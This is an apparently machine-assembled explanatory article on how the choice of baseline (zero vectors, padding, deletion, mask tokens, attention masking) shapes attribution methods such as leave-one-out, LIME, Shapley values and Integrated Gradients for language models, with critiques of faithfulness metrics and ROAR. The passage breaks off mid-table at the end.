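# Choosing a baseline when explaining language model predictions by changing the input

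## What is a baseline, and why does an explanation need one?

To find out which words in the input led a language model to a particular output, people usually change the input by removing or replacing a word, run the model again and compare the two outputs. The baseline of this comparison is the altered text, or whatever stands in for the missing word. Zeros, gaps, special symbols and ordinary words have all served as baselines, and two different baselines can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

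### Tokens, models and attributions

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Film" is probably one token, while "unwatchable" may take two or three. The model stores a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and all later computation uses these vectors. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, each layer recomputes a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A word can therefore affect the output both directly and by changing the vectors of other words, which is how "not" can turn "bad" into mild praise.

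*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes the two main kinds of language model, masked and autoregressive. When a masked model is trained, a special symbol called the mask token replaces some of the words, and the model predicts each hidden word from the text on both sides of it. BERT is the best-known example. An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the tokens before it and writes text by repeating that step. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind. Autoregressive models usually have no mask token, so this popular stand-in for a missing word is unavailable for them. Either kind can also serve as a classifier, for example by outputting the probability that a film review is positive. Below, x is the input and f(x) is one such probability.

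An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to f(x). A positive score means that the part raised the output, and a negative score means that the part lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the use of these scores with a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, which gave no sign of a problem, but the attributions for one post showed that it was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

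### A word matters compared with something

Saying that "Posting" mattered means that the output would have been different without it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces this idea to the way people assign blame to a cause, which is to imagine the situation without it and compare. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes the stronger claim that calling a feature important only makes sense relative to another input in which something else replaces that feature, though people often present such explanations without mentioning the other input.

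The simplest attribution makes the comparison explicit. It is called leave-one-out, and the score of token i is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with token i replaced)

Only the word "replaced" in the formula is still undefined. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not a bad film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and someone wants the attribution of "bad". The numbers here are invented, but researchers use all four replacements.

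| What happens to "bad" | Output of the model | Attribution of "bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vector of zeros takes the place of its embedding | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A mask token takes its place | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| It disappears, leaving "not a film" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "Good" takes its place | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Every row uses the same model and sentence, and none contains a mistake. The 0.80 measures how much choosing "bad" over "good" raised the output. Had the comparison word been "terrible", the difference would presumably have been close to zero, since "not a terrible film" is also faint praise. The 0.60 comes from a comparison with "not a film", which is shorter but also means something else (it sounds like an insult). The zero vector and the mask token may be less neutral than they seem. They introduce no other word, but the model still has to produce a number for an input that may be unlike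 anything in its training. The baseline determines which causal question is being answered, so "the word 'bad' contributed 0.35" is incomplete without "compared with a mask token".

The practice is older than today's language models. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey patch across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct label for each position of the patch. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use this experiment as their standard example of explaining by removal in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied a similar method to text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They set single numbers in a word's vector to zero, erased units inside the network, or erased whole words, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct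 label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. Examples were "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review that annotators had labelled negative. Li and colleagues used such cases to find the constructions that confused their networks.

### Can a gradient do without a baseline?

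The gradient of f needs no baseline, but it measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, not how much each part contributes. It is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes very slightly. Ancona and colleagues show the difference with a formula for the capital an investor will have in ten years, C = 1.05A + 10B, where A and B are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more if it goes into B. But suppose the investor puts $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B. Compared with having invested nothing, A then contributes more than B, adding $105,000 to the final capital while B adds $10,000.

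"Compared with having invested nothing" is also a choice of baseline. If this investor would otherwise have put $95,000 in A and nothing in B, then A contributed $5,250 and B contributed $10,000, so B again contributed more. Even though we can see the whole model in a single line, we can't say what contributed most until we specify the alternative.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the reason the output is 1 and not 0. A classifier that is very sure of its prediction may well be on a similar flat stretch. Text poses a further problem because a sentence can't contain slightly less of the word "bad".

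### Where the baseline sits in LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Leave-one-out changes one token at a time, so it can misjudge the importance of words that have a combined effect or that duplicate each other's effect. Three widely used methods use larger changes. They all need a baseline too, but it appears in a different place in each method and is easy to overlook.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, describes an input as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each word that is present. It makes many altered inputs by switching random sets of words to zero, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. To run the model, LIME has to turn each row back into an input the model can process, and the baseline is whatever it puts where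 the zeros are, which can be nothing. For a classifier that counts words, LIME sets the count of each removed word to zero. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the removed patches.

A Shapley value is a token's average contribution over all orders in which the tokens could be added to the input. The idea comes from game theory, as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present, n for the total number of tokens and s for the number in S. The Shapley value of token i is

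φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i added) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

To apply this to the review sentence, we keep "a" and "film" fixed, treat "not" and "bad" as the players, and delete whichever players are absent. The table above gives 0.90 for "not a bad film" and 0.30 for "not a film". Suppose also that "a bad film" gets 0.05 and "a film" gets 0.50 (again invented). If "bad" is added first, the output falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and adding "not" then raises it to 0.90. If "not" is added first, the output falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and adding "bad" raises it to 0.90. So "bad" changes the output by −0.45 in one order and +0.60 in the other, an average of 0.075. For "not", the changes are +0.85 and −0.20, an average of 0.325. The two scores add up to 0.40, the difference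 between the outputs for "a film" and "not a bad film". Leave-one-out with the same deletions gives 0.60 for "bad" and 0.85 for "not", which add up to 1.45, far more than that difference. The scores therefore depend on the method as well as the baseline, but the baseline affects every term in both methods. If we used mask tokens instead of deletions, three of the four outputs would change, and so would the scores.

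A text of twenty tokens has about a million such sets, so practical versions use samples. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP averages the model's output over values that the absent features might have taken, so its baseline is a distribution of inputs, and its scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive form with three reasonable properties, one of which is that the scores, together with the output for an input with everything absent, add up to the prediction. The theorem holds for a given rule for turning "absent" into an actual input, but it doesn't establish which rule to use, so it doesn't make Shapley values the one correct explanation, as people sometimes suggest when they cite it.

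Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat-stretch problem by looking at gradients all the way from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. For each number i in the input, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For text, the numbers xᵢ are the entries of the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough for most networks, though a translation system needed up to 1,000.

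The scores obey a strict accounting rule, which they call completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The rule is a useful check on the computation, since a wrong sum means that the points are too far apart, but it can't show whether the baseline is a good one because it holds for any baseline. If the model gives 0.50 for an input of all zeros and 0.75 for a row of mask tokens, the scores of the words in "not a bad film" add up to 0.40 with the first baseline and only 0.15 with the second. The formula also has a factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so the score there is zero no matter how much the model depends on that value.

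Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For photographs they use a black image. For text they use the all-zero embedding, though they admit that it corresponds to no text anyone could enter. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the least important input possible. This is a reasonable hunch about the convolutional and recurrent networks they tested, but it may not hold for every model with embeddings.

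Integrated Gradients has uniqueness theorems too. According to one, it is the only method that adds up gradients along a single path and gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such results, notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same straight-line method, but that each fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

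 The baseline is likewise a given in the axioms that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists, and nothing in them favours one over another.

Even with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different results. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it alone determines the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both numbers have increased. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed Integrated Gradients, say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

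### Scoring an explanation also takes a baseline

With so many possible attributions for one prediction, researchers wanted a way to score them. What they mostly want to measure is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model did, whether or not it looks convincing to a person. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that have become standard. Both start from a rationale r, the set of tokens that an explanation picks out as important, and both use the probability f of the class that the model predicted for the full input:

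comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high because, if the rationale contains what the model relied on, removing it should make the model much less confident in its prediction. A negative value means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because a good rationale should support the prediction nearly as well as the whole text does. When an explanation gives every token a score, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

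On a set of film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for the model's attention weights (the weights with which it combines the vectors of different tokens) and 0.058 for random scores. But the attention weights agreed better with the passages that human readers had marked as evidence, so an explanation can look right to people and still be a worse guide to the model, at least by this measure. The measure can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a trick that raises comprehensiveness on one dataset from 0.13 to 0.61 while the F1 score, which measures accuracy on the task, stays at 58.2.

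The words "without" and "alone" in the two formulas leave open the same choice as "replaced" did in leave-one-out. Hase and colleagues make this choice explicit by writing both measures with a function named Replace, which someone has to specify before either measure has a value. If the rationale for "not a bad film" is the single word "bad", its comprehensiveness is its leave-one-out score, which ranges from 0.20 to 0.80 depending on the row of the table. Sufficiency often involves a bigger change, since most of the text has to be removed. Deleting everything except "not" and "bad" gives the model "not bad", which is ordinary English, while masking the rest gives it the same two words with a mask token after each.

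## What does the model receive when a word is zeroed, deleted or masked?

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each position, so anyone who removes "bad" from "not a bad film" has to decide what the sequence will contain afterwards. The table shows the sequence that each of the usual methods produces. It treats each word as one token and omits the special tokens that many models add at the start and end of a text.

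| Replacement method | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero vector | not | a | zeros | film |
| Padding or unknown token | not | a | that token | film |
| Deletion | not | a | film | |
| Mask token | not | a | mask token | film |
| Attention masking | not | a | bad, but no other position can use it | film |

Only deletion changes the position of "film". The other methods keep the text's original length and the missing word's place in it.

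What happens next depends on attention, the operation by which one position uses the vectors of others. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. The score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, and the share of attention that i gives to j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where the sum runs over all positions that i can attend to. Position i then receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share. The shares add up to 1, and since an exponential is never zero, every position gets some share unless the software blocks it. In an autoregressive model, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so replacing a word has no effect on the vectors before it.

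### Zeros, padding and unknown tokens

When a token's embedding is set to zero, the model still receives a vector at that position. BERT adds a position vector to each embedding, along with a vector that marks which of two texts the token belongs to, and then rescales the sum to a standard size. If the embedding of "bad" is all zeros, only the two added vectors are left, and the rescaling makes their sum about as large as the vector of a real word. The layers above then receive a vector that encodes the token's position but no word, which never happens in training.

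Many newer models, including Llama 3, encode position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding anything to the embeddings. In these models, the zeros reach the first attention layer unchanged, but they still affect it. Suppose the attention scores at "film" are 1 for "not", 0 for "a", 2 for "bad" and 0 for "film" itself (invented numbers). An all-zero key gives a score of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so "film" divides its attention as follows.

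| | "not" | "a" | Position 3 | "film" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sentence | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Zero vector | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Attention masking | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

When zeros replace "bad", position 3 still gets 17% of the attention from "film" but contributes nothing, so "film" receives less from the other words. The query at position 3 is also zero, so that position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. By the end of the first layer, position 3 holds a blend of "not" and "a", which "film" can use in the second layer.

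The preference for zeros comes from simpler networks. Ancona and colleagues point out that an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero if the network has no constant terms and its activation functions map zero to zero. They add that the output is often near zero even with constant terms, but they call the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary. The argument is weaker for BERT, which first adds position vectors to the word vectors, so zeroing the word vectors doesn't produce an all-zero input.

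Software adds padding tokens to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. It normally blocks attention to these tokens, so they have little or no effect during training. If a padding token replaces "bad" and attention to it isn't blocked, the model receives a vector it never learned to use. The unknown token stands for words or symbols missing from the vocabulary, and training gives it a meaning, something like "a rare name or symbol". Replacing "bad" with it makes the input look like a review with an unusual word in it.

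### Deletion

After a deletion, the model processes "not a film" exactly as if someone had written it. This is an advantage when the remaining text is ordinary English, because the input then resembles the text the model was trained on. But deletion also moves every later token one position to the left and makes neighbours of words that used to be apart. In BERT, "film" gets the vector for position 3 instead of position 4. In a model that rotates queries and keys, only the distances between tokens matter, so distances across the gap shrink by one and the others stay the same.

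Deleting a word moves each later word by one position, which probably matters little in a long text, but the change in neighbouring words can matter a great deal. For example, deleting "bad" from "not a bad film" leaves "not" negating "a film". The attribution for "bad" includes the effect of this change, and we can't tell from the score alone how large that effect is.

Removing pieces of words causes further problems. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", deleting "un" turns harsh criticism into mild praise. If the same tokenizer normally represents "watchable" as a single token, the remaining "watch" and "able" also form a sequence that the model would never receive from real text, even though it looks normal to a reader.

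### Mask tokens and attention masking

A mask token keeps the other words in place, and masked language models have learned to treat it as a word to predict. Given "not a [MASK] film", BERT computes a vector at the masked position from which it could predict plausible words, perhaps "bad", "great" or "horror". Masking "bad" is therefore closer to comparing it with an unspecified word than with no word. If the context makes the missing word easy to guess, the model may largely restore it, and the attribution will then be small even for a word that matters.

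Mask tokens also reveal how many tokens they replaced. Three in a row can hint at a rare word, because tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces.

Attention masking blocks a position without putting in a new vector. The software replaces the score for position 3 with minus infinity, which makes its share of attention zero, and the other positions divide the attention in proportion to their old shares. In the example, the share of "not" rises from 0.22 to 0.58. The false signal here is a gap at position 3, because "film" is still in position 4. Models rarely, if ever, process texts with a blocked position in the middle, although they process many with blocked padding at one end.

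The word can still affect the prediction in two ways. If the block applies only to the later layers, other positions will already contain information about "bad" from the earlier ones, so the block has to apply in every layer. Blocking attention to a position also leaves that position's own vector intact. An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the last token of a prompt can still affect the prediction through its own embedding.

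### Why "absent" looks the same as "equal to the baseline"

Most neural networks can't represent a missing input. Ancona and colleagues explain that the baseline has to be a possible input value, so the network can't distinguish a placeholder for missing information from a real input with the same value.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, they scaled the images so that the background was −1 and the ink was 1, which makes the usual baseline of 0 a mid-grey. For an image of the digit 0, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle. This seems sensible, since ink there would suggest a different digit. If they had used the background colour as the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ would have been zero for those pixels, so their scores would also have been zero and the method would have treated this evidence as missing information.

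The same thing happens with text. A model gives "not a film" the same output whether a reviewer wrote it or a researcher produced it by deleting "bad". If "good" is the replacement for every word, any "good" already in the review gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. Zeros and mask tokens avoid this problem because reviewers don't write them. But for the same reason, a classifier trained only on reviews hasn't learned how they should affect its output.

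### Where should Integrated Gradients start?

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline for every token, and it needs the model to behave sensibly between the baseline and the input. The straight line between the two passes through vectors that belong to no token. The vector halfway between a mask token and "bad", for example, is the average of their two embeddings. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, which are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the line will practically never hit another one. The method averages gradients at these in-between points, although training doesn't directly constrain what the model does there. All the words move at the same time, so at the halfway point every word in the sentence has been replaced by an average of this kind.

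Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as their baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that this vector could be close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning. Unlike a black image, a zero vector may therefore contain information.

He similarly objects that the padding embedding, which training doesn't shape, could lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also distrust padding, but because training may have changed the embedding so that it is no longer neutral. Which of them is right probably depends on the model and the software.

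Both papers recommend the mask token. Enguehard argues that training makes the token a stand-in for any word, so its embedding should ideally be equally close to every word. Sinha Roy and Kundu make much the same argument. They also measured a model's output for rows of mask tokens and rows of padding tokens, because the original advice for Integrated Gradients was to choose a baseline with an output near zero.

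| What fills the row | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Some of these values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities and are presumably raw scores. The two baselines have almost the same score for a single token, but from 25 tokens onwards only the mask baseline's score is close to zero. By the completeness rule, the attributions for a review of 100 tokens with a raw score of 3 would add up to 2.93 with mask tokens and 1.88 with padding.

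An output near zero is weak evidence that a baseline is neutral, though. Whether a raw score of zero for one class means the model is undecided depends on the other class's score. A row of 100 mask tokens is also a strange input, because BERT's training leaves most of each text visible. The claim that the mask embedding is equally close to all words is more an assumption than a finding, because training shapes what the model does with a mask token but doesn't obviously force the token's embedding into the middle of the word embeddings.

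### Paths that stay closer to real words

If the in-between vectors are the problem, one solution is to replace the straight path from the word to the baseline with one that passes near the embeddings of other words. Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren did this in 2021 with Discretized Integrated Gradients. They required each number in the vector to move in only one direction between its value in the word and its value in the baseline. A real word almost never meets this condition in every dimension, so the method picks a nearby word that comes close and adjusts the numbers that fall outside the range. The points on the path are therefore near real words but usually aren't real words. Enguehard notes that the condition isn't necessary, since the integral can also be approximated along a path where the numbers reverse direction.

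According to Sinha Roy and Kundu, these points can end up unevenly spaced and far from both the word and the baseline. They instead mark evenly spaced points on the straight line first, then look for words near each point and adjust the chosen word as before. This keeps the bent path close to the straight one.

They measured how closely each method's attributions obeyed the completeness rule. For BERT on long IMDB film reviews, the median error was 110% for the older method and 15% for theirs. On other combinations of model and dataset, their method's error was as high as 31%, which leaves a good part of the output unaccounted for.

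Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients changes the path differently, moving one word at a time from the mask token's embedding to its real embedding while keeping all the other words fixed. The in-between vectors still belong to no token, but each input contains only one of them, and the rest of the sentence is intact. Enguehard compared the methods using both baselines. The table gives their comprehensiveness (higher is better) for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on short film reviews.

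| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 |

The path through points near real words works better than the straight line when the baseline uses padding, but worse when it uses mask tokens. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between word embeddings may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

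Sinha Roy and Kundu report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for their newer bent-path method on the same model and dataset, against 0.248 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. But their method starts from mask tokens, and their figure for Integrated Gradients is almost identical to the one Enguehard got with padding. When he used mask tokens, the ordinary straight path scored 0.445. The two papers may differ in details of the set-up, but the improvement seems to have come from the baseline, with the bent path adding nothing.

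There is also a simpler way to understand Enguehard's method. Because only token i moves, the scores for all the numbers in its embedding add up to

f(x) − f(x with token i masked)

This is the leave-one-out score with a mask token. Enguehard then divides the scores of all tokens by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking. So apart from errors in approximating the integral, the method ranks tokens as leave-one-out does. Leave-one-out needs only one run of the model per token plus one for the full text, while Enguehard's method needs dozens of gradient computations per token and took about five days to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT on a single graphics processor. Its good results are therefore results for leave-one-out, and they come from a test that masks the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, which favours a score that measures the effect of masking.

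### Models without a mask token

Every position in an autoregressive model's training text contains a real token, so the model doesn't learn a symbol that means "a word is missing here". Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zeros or the padding token for GPT models, and Enguehard suggests padding for GPT-2. But GPT-2 has no padding token, so people who need one usually reuse the end-of-text token.

Recent work on larger models does the same thing on purpose. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) explain the outputs of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of their methods replaces a sentence of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens and uses the resulting drop in the log-probability of the model's answer as that sentence's attribution. They also run Integrated Gradients in 20 steps from the end-of-sequence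 token's embedding, and replace sentences with the same token when they test how faithful the explanations are.

The end-of-sequence token appears in training, but it isn't neutral. It typically separates one document from the next, which is usually about something else. Replacing a sentence in the middle of a prompt with this token may therefore also reduce the effect of all the text before it. Part of the measured drop could come from this false document boundary.

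In autoregressive models, removed information can also reach the model through the answer, because the answer can repeat facts from the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that Ana has 3 apples and buys 4 more, and the model answers "Ana starts with 3 and buys 4. She has 7." If we remove the first fact from the prompt but keep the first sentence of the answer while measuring the probability of "7", the model can still use the 3. Walker and Ewetz therefore measure the influence of every earlier sentence on every later one, including the sentences of the answer, and pass the credit back along these links to the prompt. They tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. For the smallest Llama model, the share of relevant sentences that met this criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.42 when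 they replaced sentences in this way. The procedure discards negative influences and assumes that influence adds up linearly, so it only approximates what the model does.

On the same problems, Integrated Gradients with the end-of-sequence embedding as the baseline, without the links, scored 0.55 for the smallest Llama model and 0.16 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Such a large difference within one method is worrying, though we can't tell from the experiment whether the baseline, the small number of steps or something else caused it.

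In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the solution is to train models differently. They work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. During training, the model learns to restore tokens that have been randomly replaced with mask tokens. The probability of replacement varies between 0 and 1 across blocks of text, so the model learns from blocks with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked. Madsen and colleagues say that this gives the model a trained representation of "no information at this position", whereas zeros and padding are both out-of-distribution inputs for an autoregressive model.

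The argument is a good one for leave-one-out, because masking a token in Steerling-8B produces the kind of input the model processed throughout its training. As in BERT, though, the mask token still indicates that there is some token in that position, so masking removes only the word's identity.

The argument is less convincing for Integrated Gradients from the mask embedding, the method Madsen and colleagues use to produce the scores. Training covers the two ends of the path, the mask token and the real word, but the vectors in between belong to no token in this model either, although Madsen and colleagues write that the path runs through states the model was trained on. The resulting scores may also differ from the leave-one-out scores they use to define an input token's attribution.

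Steerling-8B was trained with masks, and its developers report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. The developers were assessing their own model, and its design has several other unusual features, so the comparison doesn't show how training with masks alone affects performance.

### Removing whole sentences

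Long prompts contain too many tokens to remove one by one, and people often aren't interested in single tokens. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) divide a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. They compute attributions for the sentences first, then for smaller units within a few of them. They can also exclude uninteresting text, such as the label "Context:" in a prompt template.

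Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, while deleting a single word can put words next to each other that don't fit together. But deleting a sentence shifts the later tokens by perhaps twenty positions instead of one, and a "she" in the next sentence may no longer refer to anyone. Masking a whole sentence gives the model a long row of mask tokens, which shows how long the sentence was but leaves none of its words visible to help the model guess the rest.

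Removing a word can also affect the output quite differently from removing the whole sentence. If we remove only "Paris" from "Paris, the capital of France, hosted the games", the model can easily infer the city from the clues that remain. Leave-one-out then gives "Paris" a low score, and may give each clue a low score for the same reason. Removing the sentence takes away the name and the clues together, so the score is more likely to show that the model relied on the information. But it won't show which words carried that information, and it may still be close to zero if another sentence in the prompt also names the city.

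Access to the model limits the choice further. Zero vectors, attention masking and Integrated Gradients all require access to the model's internals. Many companies only let users send and receive text, which leaves deletion and replacement with other words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed their method to work under this restriction. When they can't obtain the probability of the original answer, they have the model write a new answer to the altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original.

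## Why does it matter if the altered text is unlike the training text?

Zeroing, masking and deleting words can all give a model an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data, and models can respond strangely to these. The clearest examples come from images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. With half of each photograph blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", whatever the photograph showed. A pattern of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was responding to the squares as well as to the loss of what they covered. Jain and colleagues also ran LIME with eight different colours in place of removed regions. The regions it ranked highest with one colour matched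 those it ranked highest with another hardly better than random choices would have.

### Lost information or unfamiliar input?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that removing features can lower a model's accuracy either because the model needed the lost information or because the altered input is unfamiliar. To separate these causes, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the dataset's average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained enough information for most of the correct predictions, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never been trained on such images.

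Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), scores attribution methods. They compute attributions for every training and test image, and replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each with the average colour. They then train five new networks on the altered training set and measure accuracy on the altered test set. They repeat the procedure for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. As with comprehensiveness, a bigger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

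Two popular methods, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did worse than a random ranking of pixels at every level of removal, although both had seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues skipped the retraining. Averaging the squares of many noisy gradient estimates, or taking their variance, did far better than random.

### The retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR measures the accuracy of networks other than the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. They add that accuracy may not drop if another copy of the same information remains.

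Jain and colleagues object that the new network is trained very differently from the original, so findings about one may not hold for the other. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the related point that ROAR mainly measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

Hooker and colleagues defended ROAR using an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which contain any signal about the label. They ranked the other 12 as the most important and removed features in that order. A linear model's accuracy fell early without retraining, but when they retrained the model, as ROAR requires, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that the early drop was misleading and that ROAR corrected it.

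But all 16 features also contain noise from a common source, and a model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel it. A smaller example makes this easier to see. Suppose the sign of z determines the label, η is noise, and there are three features:

x₁ = z + η  x₂ = 2z + η  x₃ = η

A model can recover z exactly by computing (x₂ − x₃)/2. On its own, x₃ carries no information about the label, but setting it to zero leaves z + η/2, and the model starts making mistakes. A new model trained without x₃ can compute x₂ − x₁, which also equals z, so ROAR would rate x₃ as unimportant even though the original model depended on it. The same thing probably happened in the larger dataset, where the noise is about ten times as strong as the signal. If so, the early drop correctly showed what the original model used, and ROAR measured how well the remaining inputs predict the label after retraining.

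A retrained model can also learn to use the replacements as clues. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained network can predict the label from the pattern of replaced pixels, a problem known as class information leakage. *RORA* (2024) gives an example from English grammar, where negation attaches to an auxiliary verb. The hidden word in "the plot [MASK] work" can't be "usually", because the verb would then be "works", so it may well be "doesn't". Models learned to use such clues in the pilot experiments for *RORA*.

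Such clues keep the retrained model's accuracy high, which makes a good explanation look bad. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) likewise argues that ROAR underrates explanations because retraining fits the model to whatever information is left. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR scores have a persistent bias connected with how blurry an attribution is. The poor result for Integrated Gradients may therefore be due as much to ROAR as to the method itself.

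### What determines the output for a mask token?

Hase, Xie and Bansal reject the argument about two possible causes for a single trained model. If masking "bad" lowers the output by 0.35, then replacing "bad" with a mask token caused the drop, and there is no second cause to separate out. Training on masked text might have led to a different output, but it would also have produced a different model.

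Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs are a problem because they make explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that the explanations communicate a different kind of information from what people expect. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data about which words are evidence for which label. They don't expect it to depend on technical settings chosen by the developer or on the random seed, which determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. But when an input is unlike anything in the training data, the data does little to determine the output, so the seed and settings have more influence.

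Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a mask token. Since the input has only one word, the altered input is always the same, and every attribution is

a(word) = f(word) − f([MASK])

BERT learned to process mask tokens during its original training, but the sentiment data contains no lone mask token labeled positive or negative. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, give identical outputs for every real word, but one outputs 0.50 for the mask token and the other outputs 0.80 (invented numbers).

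| Word | Output of both models | Attribution in the first model | Attribution in the second model |
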